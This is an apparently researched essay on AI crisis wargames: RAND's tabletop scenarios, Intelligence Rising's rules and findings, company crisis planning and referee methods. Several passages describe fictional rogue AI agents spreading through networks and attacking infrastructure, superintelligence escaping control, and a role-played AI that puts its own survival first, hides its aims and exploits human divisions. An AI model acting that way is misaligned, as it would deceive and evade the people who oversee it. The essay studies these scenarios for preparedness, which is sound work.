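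The role-play is light. Someone playing the Treasury Secretary should argue for the Treasury's interests and responsibilities, but doesn't have to imitate anyone who has held the job. The players' fictional staffs have already prepared several courses of action, which saves time but also gives the exercise's designers a lot of influence. If the staff papers contain four military options and one diplomatic option, the committee will probably spend most of its time on the military ones.

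In turn 2 the crisis usually gets worse, though sometimes it only moves in an unexpected direction. RAND writes this turn in advance, so the exercise doesn't need a referee to work out what the players' decisions achieve, but players never learn whether their first recommendation would have worked. CSIS, a Washington think tank, instead used an adaptive AI agent as the attacker in *Red Kraken*, an exercise about cyberattacks in a crisis over Taiwan. Each defensive choice revealed what the players cared about most, and the agent could then target whatever they had left less protected. This is more realistic, but runs are harder to compare because each group faces a different attack.

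A prewritten second turn works best when it removes something the players relied on in the first. RAND Europe did this in a version of the exercise that it developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila for European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In turn 1, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has some power over FlowGPT's developer. In turn 2, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints, so the government's power over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps.

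At the end of turn 2, the facilitator asks the players to judge their first responses with what they now know. Some sessions also include backcasting. This is the only part of the exercise about what to do now, so it is worth keeping even if the session is running late. It also gives players a chance to find problems in their own ideas. In RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI, players wanted switches that could shut down robots and other connected machines. During backcasting, two of the groups discussed how to put such switches into many different products, and they raised concerns about security and civil rights.

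### Why there is no preparation, and why the crisis is so close

RAND asks players to do no preparation so that it can run the exercise many times with many kinds of people. A senior official may agree to a two-hour meeting but refuse one that also requires 40 pages of reading. But without preparation, players arrive with very different knowledge of AI, and some will know little beyond what they hear in the expert's briefing. An expert who sounds sure that the AI can't be contained will prompt a different discussion from one who sounds doubtful. Organisers should therefore use the same written briefing in every run, along with agreed answers to the most likely questions.

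The crisis is normally set 12 to 18 months after the session. RAND chose a near date because AI is improving quickly and RAND wanted to know what a crisis might look like soon. Players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much the same as today unless the scenario says otherwise. They can therefore use what they know about their own agencies, and nobody has to spend part of the two hours describing a more distant future.

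A near-future start date makes the exercise a test of the current government and a poor way to study institutions that would take ten years to build. The scenario also becomes outdated quickly. RAND started running the rogue-AI scenario in spring 2025, and it begins in late 2025 or early 2026, so anyone who reuses it now has to update the date, the AI capabilities and the political background.

RAND repeats an exercise with different groups because each is likely to notice different things. An AI crisis could involve banks, power stations, diplomats and the armed forces, and no group of 13 people knows all of these well. To recruit for the rogue-AI scenario, RAND looked first for people in offices that worked heavily on AI policy, then added agencies with security responsibilities that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations for other participants. It mixed technical experts with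 policymakers who had no technical background, since both would probably be in the room in a real crisis.

### Robot Insurgency

This scenario, *Robot Insurgency*, is the best documented in the series. In turn 1, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In turn 2, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

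RAND ran the scenario four times over two months in 2025. In every run, the players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including steps to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further.

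These responses conflict. A government that mobilises against China in the first week will find it very hard to get China's help in the second. Players therefore asked for a way to analyse AI-enabled attacks and identify their source quickly. They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever the attacker was: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Some of these could still be serious mistakes. Isolating a data centre, for example, could do a lot of damage if it turns out not to be compromised.

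The finding about attribution is partly a result of the design, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and the players wanted to know it. The players' responses to different suspects were incompatible, which is more informative because another group might have found a plan for the first week that suited every suspect. A government could use this by deciding in advance how much evidence it needs before it acts against another state, and what it will do until it has that evidence.

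RAND learned less from Turn 2 about how to choose between responses, perhaps because the turn was too hard. Every group wanted to attack the AI, but nobody knew how, and suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread that far. When no option seems likely to work, players can list what they wish they had but can't say much about how to use it. A designer who wants to compare responses should write a second turn in which at least one response has a fair chance of working.

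#### Who the players were

Readers might assume that the report describes what officials would do. The participant table suggests some caution:

| Session | Current or former officials | RAND and other analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All four | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Officials had 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in the fourth and last session. In the first three sessions, most of the people deciding what the government needed were researchers, so any opinion that appeared only there may reflect the views of think tanks more than those of the White House. The fourth session is a useful check because its participants were all current or former officials. Every finding that Smith and colleagues report for all four exercises also came up there, including the importance of attribution and the desire to shut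 down vulnerable machines.

The European sessions avoided this problem by putting 15 to 20 senior officials in each room. Together, the three sessions probably involved about three times as many officials as the four runs of *Robot Insurgency*.

### From notes to playbooks

RAND has the notetaker listen for key issues, capabilities and playbooks. A key issue is a judgment that the players' recommendation depends on. The notetaker writes down the key issues that players name and those that the discussion implies. Analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes from every run of the scenario.

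In *Robot Insurgency*, for example, players argued about whether China was responsible. The analysts recorded this as a key issue, "Who, exactly, did this?", and listed a capability needed to answer it, the rapid analysis of AI models and the attacks they carry out. Players weren't sure whether the government should build this capability itself or arrange to borrow experts from AI companies, where most of the talent is. Because the right diplomatic response depends on who was responsible, players also wanted a playbook for starting international cooperation within days. The full report lists seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks.

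This procedure is least reliable when analysts infer needs that players only implied. If players complain that they can't reach a power company's engineers, one analyst may write "better contact lists" and another "emergency powers over utilities". The notes should separate what players said from what the notetaker concluded, so that someone else can check the conclusions against the players' words.

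Smith and colleagues usually say how many of the four groups raised a point, which is helpful, but the count is a bad measure of importance. Two groups discussed how the public would react, but they disagreed about what to ask of people. Some players favoured having civilians destroy dangerous machines, while others worried that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. Yet all four had recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which would fail if officials could not communicate. An analyst who kept only the points made by a majority would have discarded this flaw in every group's plan.

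Smith and colleagues call their RAND report an initial view and say the list of capabilities covers only what players happened to raise. They ran the exercise four times and would need many more runs of a single scenario to judge which policies are best. The team also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs as it learned what produced a sharper discussion.

The wish lists also involved no trade-offs, since players could ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care, a secure communications network and a private channel to Beijing without giving up anything. Organizers could easily fix this by giving each player 100 points at the end to divide among the capabilities. The results would still be opinions, but they would show which capabilities players would sacrifice for others.

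RAND planned a better test for later runs, in which players might start with the ability to identify the attacker quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure, to see whether it helped. In Bartels's terms, this would change the exercise from system exploration to a game of alternative conditions. RAND also proposed giving players a finished playbook and asking them to criticise it. Any government that already has an emergency plan could do this now, and would probably learn more than it would from another list of things it lacks.

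### The other scenarios

By autumn 2025, RAND had run 52 exercises across nine scenarios and collected more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, who works on the series there. At two hours each, that is about 700 places, or between 13 and 14 players a session. The total is less time than one full-time employee works in a year, although it leaves out the work of designing the scenarios and analysing the notes. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre's web page, now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The published reports cover far fewer:

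| Scenario | Crisis | Runs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two Moonshots* | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; then an American company says it has got there | 6 | 60 to 96, at ten to 16 a run |
| *Robot Insurgency* | A cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI | 4 | 50 |
| *Viral Uplift* | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race for similar weapons | 10 | 119 |
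| European exercises | Criminals misuse a government-backed AI model; then an open-weight rival appears | 3 | 45 to 60 |

In *Two Moonshots*, the American company also asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that players' recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China, and wanted to bypass normal government procedures to act in time. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

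China is a competitor in *Two Moonshots* and a possible partner in *Robot Insurgency*. Every group in *Robot Insurgency* wanted Chinese cooperation against the rogue AI, while players in *Two Moonshots* split over whether to compete or cooperate. A ministry that ran only one of these exercises could easily misjudge what its officials think about China, because the views they express depend so much on the situation the designers choose.

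*Viral Uplift* had the most players of the three American scenarios in the table. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players disagreed about whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to build or changes the threat completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is a practical choice because surveillance would also help against a natural pandemic, and its value doesn't depend on who is right about AI.

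Two other scenarios extend the series. *Cyber Surprise* was on Girven's list of forthcoming reports in 2025. In *Business and Civil Society*, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders instead of officials, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential* (2026), a discussion page about RAND's report on the scenario. This is a sensible addition because nearly every plan in *Robot Insurgency* depended on companies doing what the government asked.

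#### What the scenarios have in common

Girven promised a synthesis of the findings across scenarios, as did Smith and colleagues, but RAND does not appear to have published one yet. The reports still allow a rough comparison.

The clearest pattern across these exercises is that governments depended on AI companies for technical knowledge. In *Two Moonshots*, players couldn't tell whether the company had really built AGI. In *Robot Insurgency*, they wanted rapid analysis of the AI and thought they might need the companies to provide it. The European officials had to rely on the developer's account of its model's risks, and suggested using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. Across the exercises, players wanted governments to be able to assess AI systems independently and to have working relationships with developers before a crisis.

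International contacts are a second theme. Players in *Robot Insurgency* wanted a channel to China already in place when the crisis began, and the European officials found negotiations too slow once their crisis had started.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. All these scenarios include a technical fact that the government can't check, so requests for independent expertise were predictable. Gregory Smith is also an author of all three American reports in the table, and the same analysts tend to hear the same themes. A synthesis would be more convincing if people who hadn't written the scenarios sorted the original notes again.

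One European result is harder to explain by the exercise's design alone. Officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem because they had no agreed threshold for deciding. This debate takes a few minutes in an exercise, but the delay could matter a great deal during a real attack. A government can set a threshold at little expense, and an organiser should probably look for one first when reviewing a country's existing plans.

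### Crisis exercises at AI companies

AI companies have taken part in crisis exercises since at least June 2024, when federal officials, AI developers and cybersecurity firms simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described this as the first joint exercise of its kind. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack.

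The companies also run their own exercises in private. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a "major event" of this kind within six to 12 months, which means between April and October 2027. They didn't define the term, so people may well disagree about whether the prediction came true.

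These exercises are as much about politics as about the attack. The planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI but would be hindered by a Congress that doesn't understand the technology, an economy that depends on AI investment, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Curi reports that the planners test worst cases but focus mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now and want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

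OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable", to prepare for different circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders know little about who takes part, what the scenarios contain or what the companies change afterwards. A company exercise could be very valuable if it tested things such as how fast staff can withdraw a dangerous model and whom they call at night. Curi's report doesn't rule out that the companies test such things, but it is mostly about preparing for Congress.

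### Are these exercises a form of persuasion?

Five days later, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that the AI industry was reusing a story from 30 years of debate about cybersecurity. In this story, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and politicians will act only after the catastrophe unless fear of the scenario persuades them sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people are worried about it.

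Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the early 1990s RAND developed a formal method under that name and used it for exercises on cyberattacks. In an exercise RAND published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Iran and the United States are now at war, and Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. This is a reason for caution about whether such scenarios hold up over time, but it is one case, and it concerns what Iranian hackers could do rather than what advanced AI could do.

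Lawson makes a more serious charge about the companies' motives, comparing their exercises to content marketing that tells Congress a story the companies want it to hear. Lawson's earlier paper, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, describes how some cybersecurity advocates used stories of collapsing infrastructure to get attention. The tactic seemed to work, since the United States created a White House cybersecurity post and a military Cyber Command. In the newer essay, Lawson adds that appeals to fear often backfire.

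Curi's reporting supports much of this about the companies. Companies that expect a disaster, keep their preparations private and put most of their effort into shaping the laws that follow are doing a good deal of lobbying. But private exercises are a poor way to frighten the public, and a company that sincerely expects a disaster would want to talk to Congress too. The test is whether the company changes anything about itself because of an exercise.

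The charge fits RAND less well. It publishes its scenarios and findings, so sceptics can challenge them, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Still, *Robot Insurgency* is very close to the kind of story Lawson has in mind, and officials who spend two hours on it may leave thinking a robot uprising is more likely than they did before. The exercise provides no evidence for that belief, because the organisers decided that the attack would happen, and facilitators should explain this at the start and end.

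Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some researchers are making wargames more systematic. Planning is worthwhile even if a catastrophe is unlikely, because a two-hour session costs very little and many of the measures it leads to would also be useful in ordinary emergencies. A hospital needs backup systems whether a rogue AI, a criminal gang or a flood has cut off its network.

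Organisers can meet much of the criticism by choosing less dramatic crises. Curi describes a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a single hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. An exercise based on this would involve no blackouts or deaths, and officials are much more likely to face this kind of crisis. They would still have to decide when a series of incidents becomes a crisis, which the Europeans found very hard.

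Another useful variant would be a false alarm. Players would get the first turn of *Robot Insurgency*, then learn in the second that the cause was a faulty software update, not an attack. In RAND's sessions, uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses. A false alarm would show how much damage those responses do when there is no attacker.

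## Running a longer game with competing teams

In a game with competing teams, players find out how a rival would respond to their plan, which they don't in RAND's exercises. Such a game takes longer because the teams need several turns to react to each other's moves. Even an abridged game of Intelligence Rising takes about three hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (March 2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but "it just doesn't work".

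### How Intelligence Rising works

The game normally has four teams, usually of two or three players each: the American and Chinese governments and two companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The radically transformative AI they compete to develop would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A turn represents two years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe two kinds of decision that each team makes in a turn:

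- *Policy actions* can be almost anything, such as passing a law, hiring a rival's researchers or blockading Taiwan. A team gets only two per turn, so it has to choose what to pay attention to.
- *Research allocation* divides the team's AI research capacity, which stands for its researchers, data and computing power, among the projects on a *technology tree*. The tree shows which advances a team needs before it can attempt others.

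The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Radically transformative AI becomes possible at the fourth level. Earlier advances give teams new products and capabilities but also create "concerns", harms that players can try to reduce with their policy actions.

Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft (influence), hard (military) and cyber. The facilitator tracks global stability, which starts at seven out of ten. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

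All teams commit to their moves before they see anyone else's, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. Each team therefore has to guess what the others will do, and it may spend a turn preparing for an attack that nobody planned. Teams can also keep a policy action or their research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves it privately. Dice determine many uncertain outcomes, including an American election every second turn and whether a finished AI system is safe.

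### An example turn

This turn and its numbers are invented. Each unit of research capacity gives a team one die to roll, a rule from the game's first structured version. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a six, and a cyberattack succeeds if the attacker's cyber power plus a die roll is higher than the defender's cyber power plus a die roll.

In the third turn, Alphabet leads in research. During the negotiations, the two governments agree to hold talks on AI safety, and Alphabet promises the American team that it will keep working on safety. The teams then write down their moves:

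| Team | First policy action | Second policy action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Retrain workers who have lost jobs to AI | Hold safety talks with China | One die on safety |
| China | Hold safety talks with the United States | Secret: steal Alphabet's research | One die on safety |
| Alphabet | Recruit researchers abroad | Lobby against a licensing law | Four dice on the next level, two on safety |
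| Tencent | Fund university scholarships | Secret: help China with the theft | Four dice on the next level |

Alphabet's four dice give it a 1 − (5/6)⁴ = 52 percent chance of reaching the next level. With all six dice it would have had a 67 percent chance, so its safety work lowers its chance by 15 percentage points.

China and Tencent have a combined cyber power of 6 against Alphabet's 4, which gives the theft a 72 percent chance of success. The American team could have cut that chance to 42 percent by using an action to add 2 points to Alphabet's defences, but it would have had to give up either the retraining or the talks.

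Suppose Alphabet's project and the theft both succeed. The facilitator announces Alphabet's advance, adds a concern about unemployment and lowers global stability from 5 to 4. The facilitator then privately tells the Chinese teams that they have a copy of Alphabet's research. The American team starts the fourth turn planning around a lead it has already lost, with an election due at the end of that turn.

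### From free role play to the policy tree

The game had almost no rules at first. Players chose their own roles and could do whatever they had time for, and the facilitator decided what happened. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports on more than 30 events, most of them unstructured, with 3 to 70 participants. To keep play realistic without making it dull, the designers suggested that about one in ten of a player's actions should be one the player thought had only a 10 percent chance of being taken in real life.

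This format covered a wide range of subjects, from AI and religion to trade in computer chips. But every game was different, which made patterns hard to see, and the results depended heavily on how the facilitator thought the world worked.

In 2019 a five-day workshop in Oxford produced the first complete structured version. It fixed the four organisations and gave each one two characters, such as a president and a defence minister, or a chief executive and the head of an AI lab. It also introduced the technology tree and the research dice. As new technologies became available, the choice overwhelmed players, and some picked at random or took the first option that seemed good enough. The later two-lane tree is much simpler.

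A second workshop followed in February 2020, before the pandemic forced the game online, where players used shared slides and chat channels. The designers added the victory conditions, the shared losses and the concerns during these revisions. When in-person games resumed in 2022, the facilitators noticed that players were less distracted by email and came up with more creative moves. The facilitators also found the story easier to follow when they weren't monitoring several video calls and a stream of private messages. *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where much of this work took place, lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an educational board game.

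In 2023 the designers added a *policy tree*, which reflects newer research on how to govern the most advanced AI. It probably also helps players on government teams, who had often struggled to think of effective regulations. But players may choose policies from the tree instead of inventing their own. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their study, so their findings apply to the older rules. Anyone who commissions a game should ask which version they will get.

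### Who played, and how the facilitators remembered it

The 43 games in the study took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and had 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people:

| Group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
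| Other training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Twenty-one of the 43 games were in the United Kingdom. In at least 25, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their moves were therefore better informed than a random group's would be, but the list has no category for governments, and the game is largely about government decisions. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios about hopes of bringing the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration.

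After each game, the facilitator was supposed to complete a form describing the main events and ranking 11 themes, such as espionage and military threats. Only 17 of the games have this form. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

The study's findings come from three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games and asked for separate lists of answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how running them had changed the facilitator's own views. The three then met to sort their answers into groups.

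Collecting the answers separately kept the first person to speak from influencing the others. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. They also relied largely on memory for the 26 games without a form. The study therefore mostly gives frequencies in words such as "often" and "in quite a few games", and a reader can't tell how many games these mean. A team that wants to report results should have a notetaker complete the form before the players leave.

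### What kept happening

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They competed for researchers, and companies close to radically transformative AI left safety work until very late or tried to get governments to pay for it. In most games, states raced each other by way of the companies they backed. In a large minority, states competed directly, usually after nationalising or partnering with a company.

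The team or alliance in second place sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Over the years, the facilitators became much more worried that this could happen in reality, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it permanently may feel justified in taking enormous risks. They now think a good outcome often requires an agreement that guarantees each side's independence whoever wins the race. They have also become more willing to accept China winning if such an agreement is in place.

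Theft was common throughout. Teams used cyber power to spy early in the game and to steal AI research near the end, when one side often led in research and the other in cyber power. A successful theft in the last turn could erase a lead. Building up cyber power seemed more destabilising than building up armies, possibly because teams could do it in secret.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and these agreements often failed. The facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not complying. The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification.

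In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan, mainly to control its chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they made the world less stable. Governments were usually still dealing with the harms of the last product while companies worked on the next. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

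No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern. The facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team this option in almost all the games, and many players were already worried about AI safety before they played.

### Results from the rules and results from the players

A game's designers can produce a result by writing it into the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rule beside most of their recurring results, so readers can check for this. The table below uses that list and their descriptions of play to separate the influence of the rules from that of the players' choices.

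| Recurring result | What the rules contribute | What the players contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Governments fall behind companies | New technology creates concerns unless governments act early | Cautious, unoriginal policies |
| Teams steal research | Cyber power and secret actions | Frequent use of both, often while condemning others in public |
| Agreements break down | A secret opportunity to defect, in some games | The decision to defect |
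| American policy swings | An election every second turn | How they play the new president |
| China and its company act as one | Nothing; they are separate teams | They sit together and plan together |
| Nobody delays deployment | Victory conditions and a fixed end to the game | They turn down an explicit offer to wait |

Governments fall behind in the game mostly because its designers deliberately built it so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight. Players can learn what falling behind feels like, but the outcome doesn't show that real governments will.

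Some of the danger of having many AI developers also comes from the rules. When several teams finish in the last turn, each rolls separately for safety, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. If each system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, two are both safe 49 percent of the time and three are all safe 34 percent of the time. This is a reasonable way to model the risk if failures are independent and nobody can contain an unsafe system. The way the games ended gives someone who rejects either assumption no reason to change their mind about the danger.

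The facilitator adds assumptions too. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the facilitator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The facilitator, rather than any player, supplied that link. A government considering a real ban would learn only that an informed person thinks the link is plausible.

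Results that come from the players can also mislead. Players usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the companies as the most reckless. Most of the players were from the United States and Europe. The facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and doubted that the players who seemed confident were more accurate. The pattern is evidence of how Western people interested in AI imagine China, and the game would be worth repeating with Chinese players.

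The teams' refusal to delay is the most interesting result, because no rule required it and the players had reasons to delay. But the result is hard to apply to real companies, because a team that deploys an unsafe system in the last turn risks only losing a game, which it can't win by waiting. Some players probably also wanted to see how the story ended after four hours of play. The designers could test these explanations by hiding which turn is the last, or by giving every team points for a safe ending, and counting how many teams then wait.

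The free role plays provide a partial check on the rules. Secret research, espionage, poaching of researchers and international agreements all came up in those games, which had no cyber power score or technology tree. This suggests that people would think of these things without prompting, although the facilitators also helped create what happened.

Some evidence suggests that role play can predict real decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices predicted decisions in a conflict very poorly when they only imagined being in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the conflict did much better. Those researchers could compare the predictions with what the parties had actually decided, but nobody can do that yet for a race to radically transformative AI.

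The study openly states its biggest limitation. The facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, and they recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, so the players came from similar circles too. Facilitators and players could all share a mistaken belief about how AI companies behave without noticing. A game run by someone who had no part in the design, for officials or business people who don't follow AI, would be a much stronger test than another 43 games of the same kind.

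The designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median forecasts, partly to make the game more dramatic, and told players so afterwards. By 2024 the faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate.

### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project has its own four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people, which it says it has run more than 30 times. Past players include AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists.

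The story starts in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The project chose this moment because it was the last that felt close to a robust prediction. After that, governments might consider extreme measures, and the players decide which ones.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (Steven Adler, 2025) describes a session with about a dozen people. One played the American president, another played the president's chief of staff, and a third represented the entire AI safety community. Each round lasted 30 minutes and covered a few months. If the introduction and final discussion take an hour, a four-hour session has time for six rounds, which would cover somewhat more than a year of events.

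Adler played the AI. The game began with a dice roll to decide what the AI valued, because the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil.

The most important difference from Intelligence Rising is that a person plays the AI. In Intelligence Rising, the teams build AI and dice decide whether it is safe. An AI played by a person can make promises, hide its aims and exploit quarrels between the humans. The weakness is that the player is only human, and Adler points out that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans. The game can also overstate the AI's abilities if the facilitator lets a doubtful plan succeed because a superintelligence might have found a way to make it work.

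Most games end with the development of superintelligence, which sometimes does what people intended and is sometimes misaligned. Governments sometimes notice too late, which leaves the leading company with the power. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. These outcomes show the range of stories the exercise can produce, but they are weak evidence of how likely each one is, because every game starts with a stolen model and an AI that is about to speed up its own development.

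Organizers can also use the exercise to compare different conditions. In one version, the American government was far more competent and more worried about AI than people expect. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, the Chinese government was the more competent and worried one, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and less influence abroad, so it had little to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't share its fears. One game of each version is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, and the Chinese team had only about nine months of game time before superintelligence. But the contrast gives planners a reason to investigate what China could offer the United States in return for a pause.

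The project says that many participants found the exercise helpful for thinking about how AGI might go, and Adler's title describes a change of mind. People who volunteer to spend an afternoon on a simulated AI crisis are likely to value the exercise, so these reports do not measure how it affects players.

In 2025 the project advertised for a developer to build an online version. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* set a goal of eventually reaching millions of players. Language models could play the other characters, so the game would not need a facilitator. One reader advised the team to allow for any mix of people and language models from the start, because adding more human players later would be difficult. Another had found very little on the project's website and asked where the exercise's rules were described. The online version does not appear to have come out.

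The lack of published rules makes it harder to learn from the AI Futures Project's exercise without inviting the project to run it. Another team can use the Intelligence Rising papers to build a similar game and see which rules might have produced a result, but it can't do either with the AI Futures Project's exercise.

### Larger and more specialised games

Other designers have changed the number of players or the question the game explores. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes an early preview in Berkeley of *The Endgame*, a game by D. Scott Phoenix for about 40 players. With that many people, investors can be a separate role alongside AI companies and the Chinese government. But no single person can follow everything, so a sponsor who wants usable records would need a notetaker for each group.

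In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played a game in Warsaw about what AGI would mean for their work. *AGI animals wargame* reports that moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode the players' efforts. Mass mobilisation, one of the movement's standard tactics, struggled against political crackdowns and governments' fear of unrest under the threat of war.

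The designers of Intelligence Rising had seen something similar in their early free role plays. Players who neither did advanced AI research nor governed those who did had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome, which is one reason the later game has only four teams. That works well for studying a race, but a charity, a small country or a trade union needs to know what it can do while others race, and it will learn more from a game in which it has its own team. The story should also start early enough for that team to act before the great powers are close to war.

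## Deciding what players' moves achieve, with human or AI referees

Once players' moves affect what happens next, someone has to decide what each move achieves. Larger games have a separate team of referees for this, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a *white cell*.

In a game about a tank battle, the referee can look up how often one kind of gun destroys one kind of tank, but no comparable data exist for AGI. If a team proposes a treaty to halt the training of advanced AI, the referee can't check whether rivals complied with an earlier halt, because there hasn't been one, and has to rule based on their own beliefs about treaties. The players learn those beliefs from the ruling and plan their next moves around them.

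The wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin argued in 2013 that referees are the "dominant player", although people wrongly treat them as impartial controllers. In Epstein's summary of the argument (*Thumb on the scale*, 2026), whoever decides how moves turn out controls the reality that everyone else sees. Downes-Martin therefore recommended analysing referees' behaviour in the same way as players'. In the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, for example, an analyst should record the link between the chip ban and an invasion of Taiwan as the facilitator's move, because a different ruling would have given both governments a different crisis.

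### Four methods and one roll of the die

Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame, settled moves with tables and dice in the 1820s. By the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Wargamers still use both approaches, and two others that fall between them or add more people:

- *Rigid* adjudication follows fixed rules. It limits the referee's bias but copes badly with moves the designers didn't foresee.
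- *Semi-rigid* adjudication starts from the result the rules give, which the referee may then adjust or overrule.
- *Free* adjudication relies on the referee's professional judgment.
- *Estimative* adjudication asks several people for the chance that a move succeeds. They decide independently, reveal their answers at the same time, and use the median.

Suppose the American team asks the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing chip-making machines in China. The player puts the chance of success at 60 percent and gives two arguments for it and one against. Under the rules in Epstein's experiment, the target on a 20-sided die is (100 − 60) ÷ 5 + 1 = 9, which 12 of the 20 faces, or 60 percent, meet or exceed. The referee then adds one point to the roll for each argument in favour and subtracts one for each argument against, up to three points either way. (Resources can also change the roll, but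 this example ignores them.) The die shows 10.

| Method | How the referee sets the odds | Lowest roll that succeeds | Chance of success | Result of a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Target 9, and 1 added to the roll | 8 | 65% | Success |
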